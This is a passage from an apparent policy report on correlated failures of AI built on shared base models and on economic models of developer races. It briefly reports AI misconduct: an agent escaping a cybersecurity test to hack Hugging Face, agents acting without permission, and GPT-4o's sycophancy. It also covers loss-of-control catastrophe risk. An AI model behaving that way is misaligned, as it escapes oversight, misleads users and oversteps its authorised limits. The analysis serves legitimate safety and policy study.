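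The duty to report serious incidents has a similar gap. The duty covers deaths and serious harm to health, but it covers a disruption of critical infrastructure only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. OpenAI fully restored its service after the June 2025 outage, so even if the outage had stopped essential work at hundreds of hospitals, the duty might not have applied unless patients had been harmed.

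The AI Act can still help indirectly. It requires developers to give companies that build on their models information about the models' abilities and limits, which may help those companies notice a blind spot. The Commission could also ask a developer how widely deployers use its model before deciding whether to restrict it. It would need this information because withdrawing a popular model would cut off its users as suddenly as the US directive did in June 2026.

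### Health, energy and government

Outside finance, regulators mostly examine one product or one organisation at a time. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, publishes a list of devices that use AI. It has said it will explore ways to mark those built on base models, which would show how many there are. But hospitals also use AI to write notes, book appointments and answer messages. Much of this software doesn't count as a medical device, so it wouldn't be on the list, although a single outage could affect every hospital that uses it.

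Electricity regulators have the same difficulty with suppliers. In North America, a mandatory standard called CIP-013 requires many grid operators to manage the cybersecurity risks of the technology they buy, but it places no duties on their suppliers. If forty grid operators bought forecasting tools built on the same base model, each could meet the standard without knowing that the others relied on that model.

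The EU's general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, covers energy, health and public administration. It requires organisations to consider the security of their direct suppliers, and it regulates cloud companies themselves. It also allows member states, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency to jointly assess the risks of a critical technology supply chain. They could use this power to study base models across all three sectors, which is more than most financial supervisors can do. But such an assessment would not let them inspect a developer or direct what it does, which a Lead Overseer can at least attempt under DORA.

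Governments can order their own departments to disclose what AI they use. In the UK, central government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about people or deal directly with the public. The standard form has fields for outside suppliers and the model behind the tool. Anyone could therefore start counting how many public services depend on the same base model, though the count would often miss tools that only help civil servants with internal work.

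## Which new measures would reduce correlated failure?

The cheapest proposals mostly prepare organisations for outages and bad updates, and several of them would probably work. Shared blind spots are much harder to deal with, because an organisation that buys from a second developer may get a model that makes the same mistakes.

### Registers of the models inside products

A register of which base model each important product runs on would help identify the products affected by a faulty model, much as a carmaker's parts records let it recall every car with a faulty brake. Sector supervisors could run the register. Deployers would report the model and its version, the company that hosts it, the task it performs, whether it updates automatically, and what could replace it. Banks in the EU already report their technology contracts, so they would have less to add than hospitals.

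With a register, a supervisor could have found out within minutes in June 2026 which banks used Claude Fable 5. Supervisors could also use it to decide whom to warn after someone finds a dangerous flaw, though a register doesn't prevent failures by itself. The main drawback is paperwork, because an entry goes out of date whenever a vendor changes its model. The law would also have to require vendors to disclose which model they use, since some keep the name to themselves, as Cursor did. The register would also be a security risk, because anyone who stole it could see every hospital exposed to a particular jailbreak.

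A register that lists models by name can also miss shared weaknesses. It would list the Google and Writer models that made almost identical mistakes on Helm as two unrelated entries.

### Audits of shared mistakes

A supervisor or an independent laboratory could audit for such hidden similarities by sending the same cases to many products and comparing their mistakes. It would need access to the finished products, because deployers' own instructions and filters change the results.

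*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing whether AI-written programs fail independently, which an auditor could adapt. Like error correlation, it compares the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. For example, two products that fail on 20 and 30 of 1,000 cases should share fewer than one failure on average if their mistakes are unrelated. If they share 12, the auditor has good reason to look for a common cause. The researchers analysed ordinary and extreme cases separately so that a few very hard cases would not dominate the result. They also read the faulty programs and found that those with different patterns of failure often contained the same underlying fault.

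The auditor has to pay experts for the right answers and use new cases each time so that developers can't train on the old ones. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports that Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, worries that developers make their models more alike when they all chase the same narrow test scores. An audit with fixed, published cases could also make models more alike.

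Audits can also miss rare failures. If an audit of 3,000 cases finds none where all of a sector's products fail together, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. And an auditor who shares the models' blind spot won't think to include the cases that would reveal it.

### Stress tests and rehearsed switching

In a sector-wide stress test, a central bank or health ministry would give every organisation the same scenario, such as a legal order that withdraws a popular model on a Friday evening. Each organisation would report which tasks would stop, how soon they could resume, and which model it would switch to. Adding up the answers is the important step, because a plan that works when one bank tests it alone may fail when many banks use it at once. If 60 of 100 banks use one developer, 40 use another, and the 60 have all chosen the second developer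 as their reserve, an outage at the first would mean the second suddenly had to serve two and a half times as many banks.

A financial supervisor could also test whether many firms' trading systems react alike by feeding copies of them the same false report in a simulated market. Ross and colleagues did something close to this and found that pricing errors rose steeply with AI's share of trading. A supervisor could therefore look for the share at which the market becomes unstable. Such tests mostly require staff time, but they cover only the events that someone thought of, and firms have an incentive to overstate the quality of their plans.

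Rehearsals are more convincing because the deployer runs its work on the reserve model for a day. It has to pay for a second contract, adapt its instructions to the other model and accept somewhat worse results that day. Supervisors could require rehearsals for essential tasks. This would be one of the most useful things they could do about outages, since so few UK financial firms have tested a plan for leaving a supplier.

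Manual work is the only reserve that doesn't depend on any model, but it is slow, and people forget skills they never use. A bank that has replaced most of its loan officers could perhaps process urgent applications by hand for a few days, but not for a month. Switching to a reserve can also help after a bad update or a jailbreak, if someone notices the problem.

### Staggered updates

A developer could release each new version to 1% of its deployers, wait, and then extend it to the rest one group at a time. Putting organisations that can stand in for one another into different groups would help prevent a faulty update from reaching every hospital in a city on the same day. The developer would need error reports from each group, which it could compare with reports from deployers still on the old version.

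OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy three days after it began releasing the update. If it had released the update to only a small group for the first week, most users would never have encountered the problem, assuming that OpenAI could still have spotted it with so few people affected. But a gradual release doesn't catch a flaw that appears only in unusual conditions. Microsoft, for example, had an update that ran for months before it caused an outage.

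Staggering updates would also leave some deployers exposed to a jailbreak until the repair reached them. A developer would therefore need a faster route for urgent repairs, which could also contain mistakes.

### Diversity rules in public procurement

Governments buy AI for thousands of offices, so they could require agencies to use different models without regulating private companies. The blogger prue (2025) proposes this requirement in *AI in Government*, with the strictest rules for national security, courts and essential infrastructure. Purchasing offices would administer it, and taxpayers would pay for extra contracts and for staff who know more than one system.

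The post cites a US Department of Defense policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two factories to be able to make each critical military chip. This is a good precedent for protecting supply, because a fire at one factory would not have stopped deliveries. But any mistake in a chip's design would have affected the chips from both factories.

A second AI supplier has the same limitation. Outages at two developers usually have separate causes, and they are obvious when they happen. If each model is unavailable 1% of the time and the outages are unrelated, both are unavailable only 0.01% of the time. But when the first model gives a confident wrong answer, the deployer has no signal to switch. An agency could run both models all the time and compare their answers, but this would reveal only the mistakes they don't share.

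### Independently written programs that failed together

Software engineers have argued about a similar idea for decades. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of the programs' answers. If the teams make different mistakes, the majority outvotes each one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the method to 1978 and notes that it was always expensive, because N versions cost about N times as much as one.

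*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

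Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been unrelated. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some of the programs that failed together came from different universities. Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers.

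Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a small classroom exercise with casual programming and too little testing. They expected a more rigorous process to remove most of the faults, and said that identical faults had been rare in their own experiment. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, almost five years after their first results. Their main point was that the critics had counted identical faults without testing how often programs failed together, which can also happen when the faults differ. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs that used a development method close to the critics' own and included one of the critics as a participant. That study also found that the failures were not independent.

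Knight and Leveson were right that the programs' failures were not independent, but they never claimed that voting was useless. According to their reply, single programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, while groups of three that voted failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the failures had been unrelated, groups of three would have failed on about 0.0001% of cases, several hundred times less often than single programs.

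Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent in software that must be extremely reliable. US aviation rules allow critical systems about one failure in a billion hours. Someone testing a single system would wait more than 100,000 years, on average, to see one.

AI has made the 1986 experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI agents that write and run code, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. At least two of these programs then failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were unrelated. Many programs had confused the smallest circle that contains three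 points with the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from two better programs outvoting a single bad one, which accounted for more than half of all the failures, rather than from diversity among good programs.

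Nogueira and colleagues found a similar limit across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Yet the single-model groups were more reliable overall, at 0.94, perhaps because more of them came from strong models. An agency that adds a weaker model for variety may therefore make worse decisions.

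These experiments tested software, not judgements about patients or borrowers, so they are only indirect evidence about most uses of base models. But their results agree with the direct comparisons of models' answers, which also found shared mistakes.

### Training models to make different mistakes

Developers might try to create diversity during training. Cohen and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may be wrong about a person. Its training data may contain nobody like that person, or the data may be adequate but random choices during training lead to a wrong answer.

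Training again with new random choices helps in the second case. The researchers prove this for training methods that are stable, meaning that if the random choices stay fixed and the data change to another sample from the same population, the prediction rarely changes. If it changes with a probability of at most ρ, and a single model is wrong about a person with a probability q below one half, then k models trained on the same data are all wrong with a probability of at most

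(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This holds for all but a share √ρ of the possible training samples. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, then for at least 90% of samples, three models would all be wrong at most 0.8% of the time. But such stable methods need a lot of data. Giving each model its own sample is usually more efficient, and it makes their mistakes unrelated.

When the data contain nobody from a group, only more data will help, because retraining can't supply the missing information. Cohen and colleagues warn that running several models without that additional data gives "false security". Their proofs cover yes-or-no predictions from random samples. Base models are a harder case because developers train them on much of the same internet text, and it would be hard to divide that text between developers without making each model worse.

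A procurement rule should therefore depend on the failure it addresses. For loss of access, agencies need a second model with a different developer and host. In Europe, the second model should preferably come from a different country, because one US order could apply to several American developers. For blind spots, agencies would have to use audits to choose pairs of models with little overlap in their mistakes, since choosing different brands doesn't ensure this. Nogueira and colleagues found that some pairs overlapped much less than others.

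Agencies could also run two models on the same case and take a precaution when the results differ. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A benefits office could send a claim to a human official when two models disagree. These reviews would take staff time, and they would not help claimants whom both models misjudge.

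### Caps and capital charges

A cap would limit the share of a sector's essential work that can run on one model, for example to a third. A capital charge would require a bank that depends heavily on a popular model to fund itself with more of its owners' money, which would make dependence more expensive. Financial supervisors could administer either measure, using a register to measure dependence.

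A cap would not make each model fail less often. If three models each serve a third of the banks, instead of one model serving them all, each outage stops a third as many banks, but the sector has three times as many outages. If harm is proportional to the number of banks that stop, total harm stays the same. If harm grows with the square of that number, each outage does a ninth as much harm, and total harm falls to a third.

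In return, some banks would have to give up the model they think is best, and the supervisor would have to decide which ones. With a charge, the banks make that choice themselves, but the supervisor must guess how high to set it. A charge of €1 million a year won't persuade a bank to spend €5 million on a second model. The extra capital would cover losses but wouldn't restart payments. Both measures could also push banks towards models that make the same mistakes. Supervisors should probably wait for good audits before trying either.

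### Lotteries for scarce places

Random selection can reduce systemic exclusion even when every employer uses the same model. If ten employers each interview 20 of the same 100 applicants and all follow one ranking, 80 people get no interview. If each employer instead interviews the top ten and draws the other ten at random from the next 40, each of those 40 has a one-in-four chance with every employer. About 6% of them would get no interview, so the total without one falls from 80 to about 52.

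Employers, universities and housing offices could hold lotteries among higher-scoring applicants using the scores they already have, if they also know how unreliable small differences in score are. The drawback is that they would see some weaker candidates. Employers would need to hold separate draws, since a shared one would exclude the same people everywhere. A good applicant whom the model wrongly puts in the bottom half would still never enter a draw. Lotteries also make no sense where places aren't scarce, as when a hospital makes a diagnosis.

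### Why correlated losses are hard to insure

Insurance works well when customers' losses are unrelated. Suppose 10,000 deployers each have a 1% chance a year of losing €1 million because of an AI failure. If the losses are unrelated, an insurer expects 100 claims a year and will rarely receive more than 130, so it can charge each customer slightly more than €10,000 a year and keep a modest reserve. If all the losses come from one shared model, the average is still 100 claims a year, but all 10,000 customers claim at once, about once a century. The insurer would then need access to €10 billion. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer would have to pay them about €500 million a year, five times the €100 million it expects to pay in claims.

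Much weaker correlation also matters, because the variance formula for AI traders applies to insurance claims too. For the 10,000 deployers, the standard deviation of the yearly number of claims is about 10 if the losses are unrelated and 100 if their correlation is 0.01.

Insurers pass much of their catastrophe risk to reinsurers, which spread it around the world. A hurricane in Florida is unlikely to coincide with an earthquake in Japan, but a fault in a popular model could cause losses in both places on the same day. Gallagher Re has warned that faults in widely used models could trigger claims in several sectors at once, and that these would accumulate differently from claims after traditional catastrophes, Reinsurance News reports. The warning appears in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a report Gallagher Re developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Testudo,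 according to *Gallagher Re: AI Risks Expose Gaps in Insurance Coverage* (2026).

Many deployers may not be insured against such losses. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* explains that existing policies often don't address false or discriminatory output, and that contracts often limit what a vendor has to pay.

Insurers also lack the information to set a price. Gallagher Re's June 2026 report *Anthropic's Fourth Way* pointed out that developers' tests were not made for insurance and measure performance more than behaviour in real use (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). Insurers also cannot have restricted-access models, such as Mythos, independently examined (Risk & Insurance, 2026, *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*). Past losses are only a rough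 guide. Insurance Business reported that the reinsurer Munich Re cited a November 2025 outage at a large technology provider as evidence of shared exposure, but estimates of the damage ranged from $5 billion to $15 billion.

With better data, insurers could charge more for dependence on a popular model, or refuse cover to deployers without a tested backup and filters against misuse. They could also exclude AI losses altogether. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, recommends that the federal government build a database of AI incidents and prepare to cover catastrophic correlated losses that private insurers can't, along the lines of the US law on nuclear accidents. Its paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls the database the cheapest of its recommendations and the one on which the others depend. Government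 cover could make insurance available, but if it were too cheap, deployers would have less reason to reduce the risk.

The ratings below are judgements about how much each measure would help if organisations carried it out well. No measure gets the top rating against shared blind spots.

| Measure | Loss of access | Shared blind spot | Model update | Reusable weakness | Similar reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
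| Register of models | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Correlation audits | Little | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Sector-wide stress tests | Some | Little | Little | Some | Some |
| Rehearsed switching | Much | Little | Some | Some | Little |
| Staggered updates | Little | Little | Much | Little; can delay repairs | Little |
| Diversity rules | Much, if hosts and countries differ | Some, if audits guide the choice | Some | Some | Little |
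| Caps or capital charges | Some | Little | Some | Some | Little |
| Lotteries | Little | Some, for scarce places | Little | Little | Little |
| Insurance | Some | Little | Little | Some | Little |

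## Why do AI developers race, and how much risk does that add?

A developer that gets ahead can win customers, investors and staff from its rivals, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Both give it a reason to go faster than the developers would choose if they decided together.

In the earlier example, developers A and B expect to earn 50 each if both slow down. If only A races, it takes 30 of B's earnings as a prize for leading. A's speed also puts B's remaining 20 at a one-in-five risk, which reduces B's expected earnings by another 4. Without the prize, each would earn 50 whoever was ahead, and racing would reduce A's expected earnings by 10, so A would slow down voluntarily.

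Even without a prize, A might race if speed had some other benefit, because A does not take the danger to B into account. Suppose racing lets A earn an extra 15 without taking anything from B. A would then expect to earn 52 by racing instead of 50, while B's expected earnings would fall from 50 to 40. Economists' models of AI races differ mainly in how strong they make these two forces, and in whether developers can watch each other and react.

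### More competitors usually mean more danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) set out the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 succeeds 70% of the time and causes a disaster otherwise. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team gains by reducing safety.

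The model also includes enmity, e, which is 0 if teams don't mind who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Suppose that n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

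s = μ/(en)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves their safety. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table gives that chance when e is 1 and μ is 2. With these values, teams can differ in skill by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

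| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the second strongest, which is a lot of risk if the two are close.

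Extra teams can also reduce the danger. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The result about knowledge does not hold in every case. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that learning about rivals can increase or reduce competition, because teams compete less when they discover they are far apart. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also make only one decision, so they can't use what they know to respond when a rival slows down.

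*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

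When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects to lose on average from reaching AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race. Suppose, using invented figures, that AGI has a 40% chance of earning the winner 100 and a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 200. The winner then loses 80 on average, but a firm that drops out while a rival builds AGI loses 120 on average, so it would rather win.

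Giving each firm more computing power can make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they spend some of it on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are more. If the model is right, a government that restricted computing power without considering the number of firms could make AGI more dangerous.

### Gan's model of three racing developers

These models show which way competition pushes developers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how far it pushes them. Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of new AI models to when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer uses a fixed share, x, of its computing power to make its AI more capable, 5% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. Progress accelerates because better AI helps with the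 research.

A catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI, would destroy every developer's earnings. In simplified notation, the hazard, or monthly rate at which it occurs if it has not occurred yet, is

(h + k × speed) × e⁻ˢ

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. h is the danger of having a model of a given capability, and k is the danger of training a more capable model, which grows with the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds.

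Slowing down means that developers reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also that they spend longer there. Gan measures the net effect by the value of a month:

V(x) = H′(x)/τ(x)

H(x) is the total hazard over the whole period. H′(x) is how fast that hazard rises as developers increase their research share, and τ(x) is how many months the extra research saves. V is therefore the hazard that one more month of delay would remove. When three developers race, V is 8.3% a month. One more month of delay would cut the total hazard from 1.39 to about 1.30, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

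Developers stop slowing down once V falls to the cost of another month's delay. Under a common rule, the only cost is that they get their money later, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month. Call this r. If N developers decide separately, V has to reach

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

before one of them will accept another month. Each of three developers counts only a third of the hazard from its own research, so V must be three times as large, or 0.75%, to make up for waiting. The rest of the formula is the prize. The size of the prize as a share of what the industry is worth is π, and κ is how much a head start helps to win it. In Gan's version, a one-year lead over two rivals who are level raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. That adds 7.5%, so a racing developer needs 33 times as much reduction in hazard as a common rule would require.

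| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
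| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule is close to a complete pause at first. Research still finishes after 69 months because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. By then, computing power has grown nearly 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than everything a developer had at the start. Nobody knows whether such growth could continue for almost six years. Most of the benefit depends on waiting that long, since a rule that allowed only a year's delay would leave the probability at 47%.

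Restraint by one developer achieves much less. If one cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead lowers the probability slightly more, to 54%, even though they respond by racing harder. Combining that requirement with a common rule would lower it to 4.1%.

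In the model, full publication would slow developers as much as a common rule. If every developer published each discovery about capability immediately, nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would also advance all the others, so that developer would have to take the whole danger into account. Real developers publish late and keep some work secret, which would bring back part of the race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals who could use the discoveries and criminals who could misuse them, so it can't show that full publication would be safe.

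### What the figures depend on

The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from *How to pace the US frontier* by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group offered the figure "for the sake of example", along with the 18 months and the three companies, and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would progress and how hard AI would be to make safe. If the probability for racing developers is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. Racing then adds 21 percentage points of risk, compared with 69 in the main case.

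Gan also assumed that developers race, by setting κ to whatever value makes three developers choose to spend 50% of their computing power on research. The model is therefore not independent evidence that real developers race, or that they do so for the prize. It can show that impatience and disregard for others' losses would not be enough to explain why developers raced that hard despite so much danger.

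The prize's share of the added risk depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the prize first, the probability falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's result. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger from its own research, the probability falls to 33%, and the prize explains the remaining 39% of the gap. Neither figure is the right one, because the forces strengthen each other. The average of the two shares is 65% in the main case and 44% in the 25% case.

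This explanation fails if the danger is small. When its probability is below about 12%, developers in the model would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median probabilities of 5 to 10%, although those answers were not specifically about developing AI at full speed.

### When developers might slow down by themselves

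Gan's developers choose a research share once and keep to it, but the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm's capability can grow at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research, rises at a constant speed g, which is below 1. A catastrophe can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, so the firms are safe if they both keep their capability level with it.

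Each unit of capability a firm gains raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single constant rate that represents the danger of racing from the threshold.

| Effective hazard | Example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
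| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

When the hazard is low, both firms expect to earn more by racing together than by pacing together. They would race even if they trusted each other completely, because they ignore the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. When the hazard is moderate, both would prefer to pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. A and B faced a similar problem when the chance of catastrophe was one in two. When the hazard is high, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer stable.

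Even when the danger is high, a leader that starts far above the threshold may race forever, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up. Faster safety research helps by making racing less attractive relative to pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two limits in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

Pacing is harder when firms can hide their best models. Suppose a rival sees a model only when the firm releases it, after a delay L. A firm that stops pacing can then race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g). With a six-month delay and g at 0.5, the lead equals three months of research at full speed. In the middle range, pacing may therefore last only if the delay is short. An embedded evaluator, an independent expert who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, could shorten the delay by reporting on internal models.

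Anthropic's public models have lagged behind its internal ones. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compared the two from late February to late September 2026, using a chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average on an index of capability.

Faster monitoring of rivals can also have a drawback. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that cannot restart after stopping and that suspect their rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both race until catastrophe. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first eliminate the chance of an early stop, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop, but the chance returns once monitoring is fast enough. A developer deciding how much to reveal would therefore need to consider how quickly its rivals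 could respond, a factor that Armstrong and colleagues left out.

### Evidence from developers' conduct

The heads of AI companies say that rivalry keeps them from slowing down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but an agreement would be hard to enforce. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single developer should decide the pace of AI. These statements fit the models, but the companies give up nothing by making them, and they shift some of the responsibility for the companies' speed to others.

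Anthropic's change of policy is stronger evidence, because the company gave up a safety commitment. In 2023 it committed to halting models that crossed certain risk thresholds. In February 2026 it announced that it would no longer do so if a competitor had already released a similar model, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. Anthropic acknowledged that its old approach risked leaving it behind its rivals.

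There is less evidence on how racing affects testing. OpenAI greatly sped up its vetting of new models over the past few years as competition intensified, according to *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*, a Reuters report in The Standard. It often ran several evaluations at once, and employees struggled to keep up with the data. In July 2026, an AI agent escaped from one of its cybersecurity tests and hacked Hugging Face. But the report doesn't give the length of earlier tests, and faster testing isn't always worse.

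It is also hard to tell whether a flawed release came from haste or misjudgement. OpenAI says that when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it trusted good test results over some expert testers' doubts, but the release could also look like an effect of racing.

Statements by people who know the companies have the same weakness. The Vanguard's *Balancing Act* reports that Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, described a "three-horse race" with Google and Anthropic, and a programming tool that a small team built in seven weeks. But he also said that many employees worked on safety. A product built quickly can still be safe. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that two researchers who have written papers with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Fortune that developers had often not put internal safeguards in place. Rivalry could explain this, but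 so could cost or inconvenience.

Developers have also slowed down without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). A company that cared only about leading would have done neither. But both decisions came after OpenAI's agents had acted without permission, so they are better evidence of how a developer behaves after a public failure than of its normal pace.

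Experiments can identify causes better than these cases can. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. The weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model behave similarly when each team knows only its own capability. However, AI developers may behave differently from participants in an experiment, who have no customers to lose and no safety staff to object.

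### Could competition make AI safer?

Customers give developers a reason to make their models reliable. A bank will soon stop paying for a model that invents figures or an agent that ignores its instructions. A reader of Armstrong and colleagues' paper argued similarly in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, that an AI needs some safety to be effective in the real world. If precautions made an AI system more useful, they would raise a team's score in the paper's model instead of lowering it, and competition would encourage safety.

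*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that safety may be profitable if customers or the fear of regulation demand it, but warns that fierce competition may distort the calculation. This seems right for rare disasters. Suppose a shortcut lets a developer release a model a month early but adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. There is a 99% chance that the shortcut causes no catastrophe in ten years, so customers would see only that the model came out sooner. Most of the people harmed by a catastrophe might never have been customers. Competition can therefore reward developers for fixing everyday mistakes while encouraging them to take risks that nobody notices.

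Another argument against slowing down is that speed can reduce danger. *AI acceleration*, a post on the blog Faster, Please!, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to risk. Gan's model includes this effect, because developers who slow down spend longer with each dangerous model. If they learned nothing from safety research in that time, the value of a month would be negative, and even a common rule would not slow them down. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much safety research can achieve during a delay.

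### What data could settle the question

Developers already have much of the information needed to find out whether rivalry makes them less careful. For every model, they could disclose how many people worked on safety tests and for how many days. Researchers could then check whether testing gets shorter when a rival is about to release something. They would have to compare models of similar capability, since a more dangerous model should need more tests.

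Sales records could show how much developers gain from being ahead. If customers quickly move to whichever model is best, a lead of a few months may bring little lasting business. That would change Gan's results considerably, because if a head start helped half as much as Gan assumes, the three developers would spend 8% of their computing power on research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%.

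OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a chance to test how rivals respond to restraint. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, UChicago Harris reports. In Gan's model, when one of three similar developers slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Records of how Anthropic and Google divided their computing power before and after the pauses could show whether they slowed down or sped up, although both companies may also have reacted to the incidents that led OpenAI to pause.

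*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that frontier developers publish information on how far they have automated their own research. This would help outsiders estimate how fast capability is growing inside the companies and how long rivals remain unaware of that growth.

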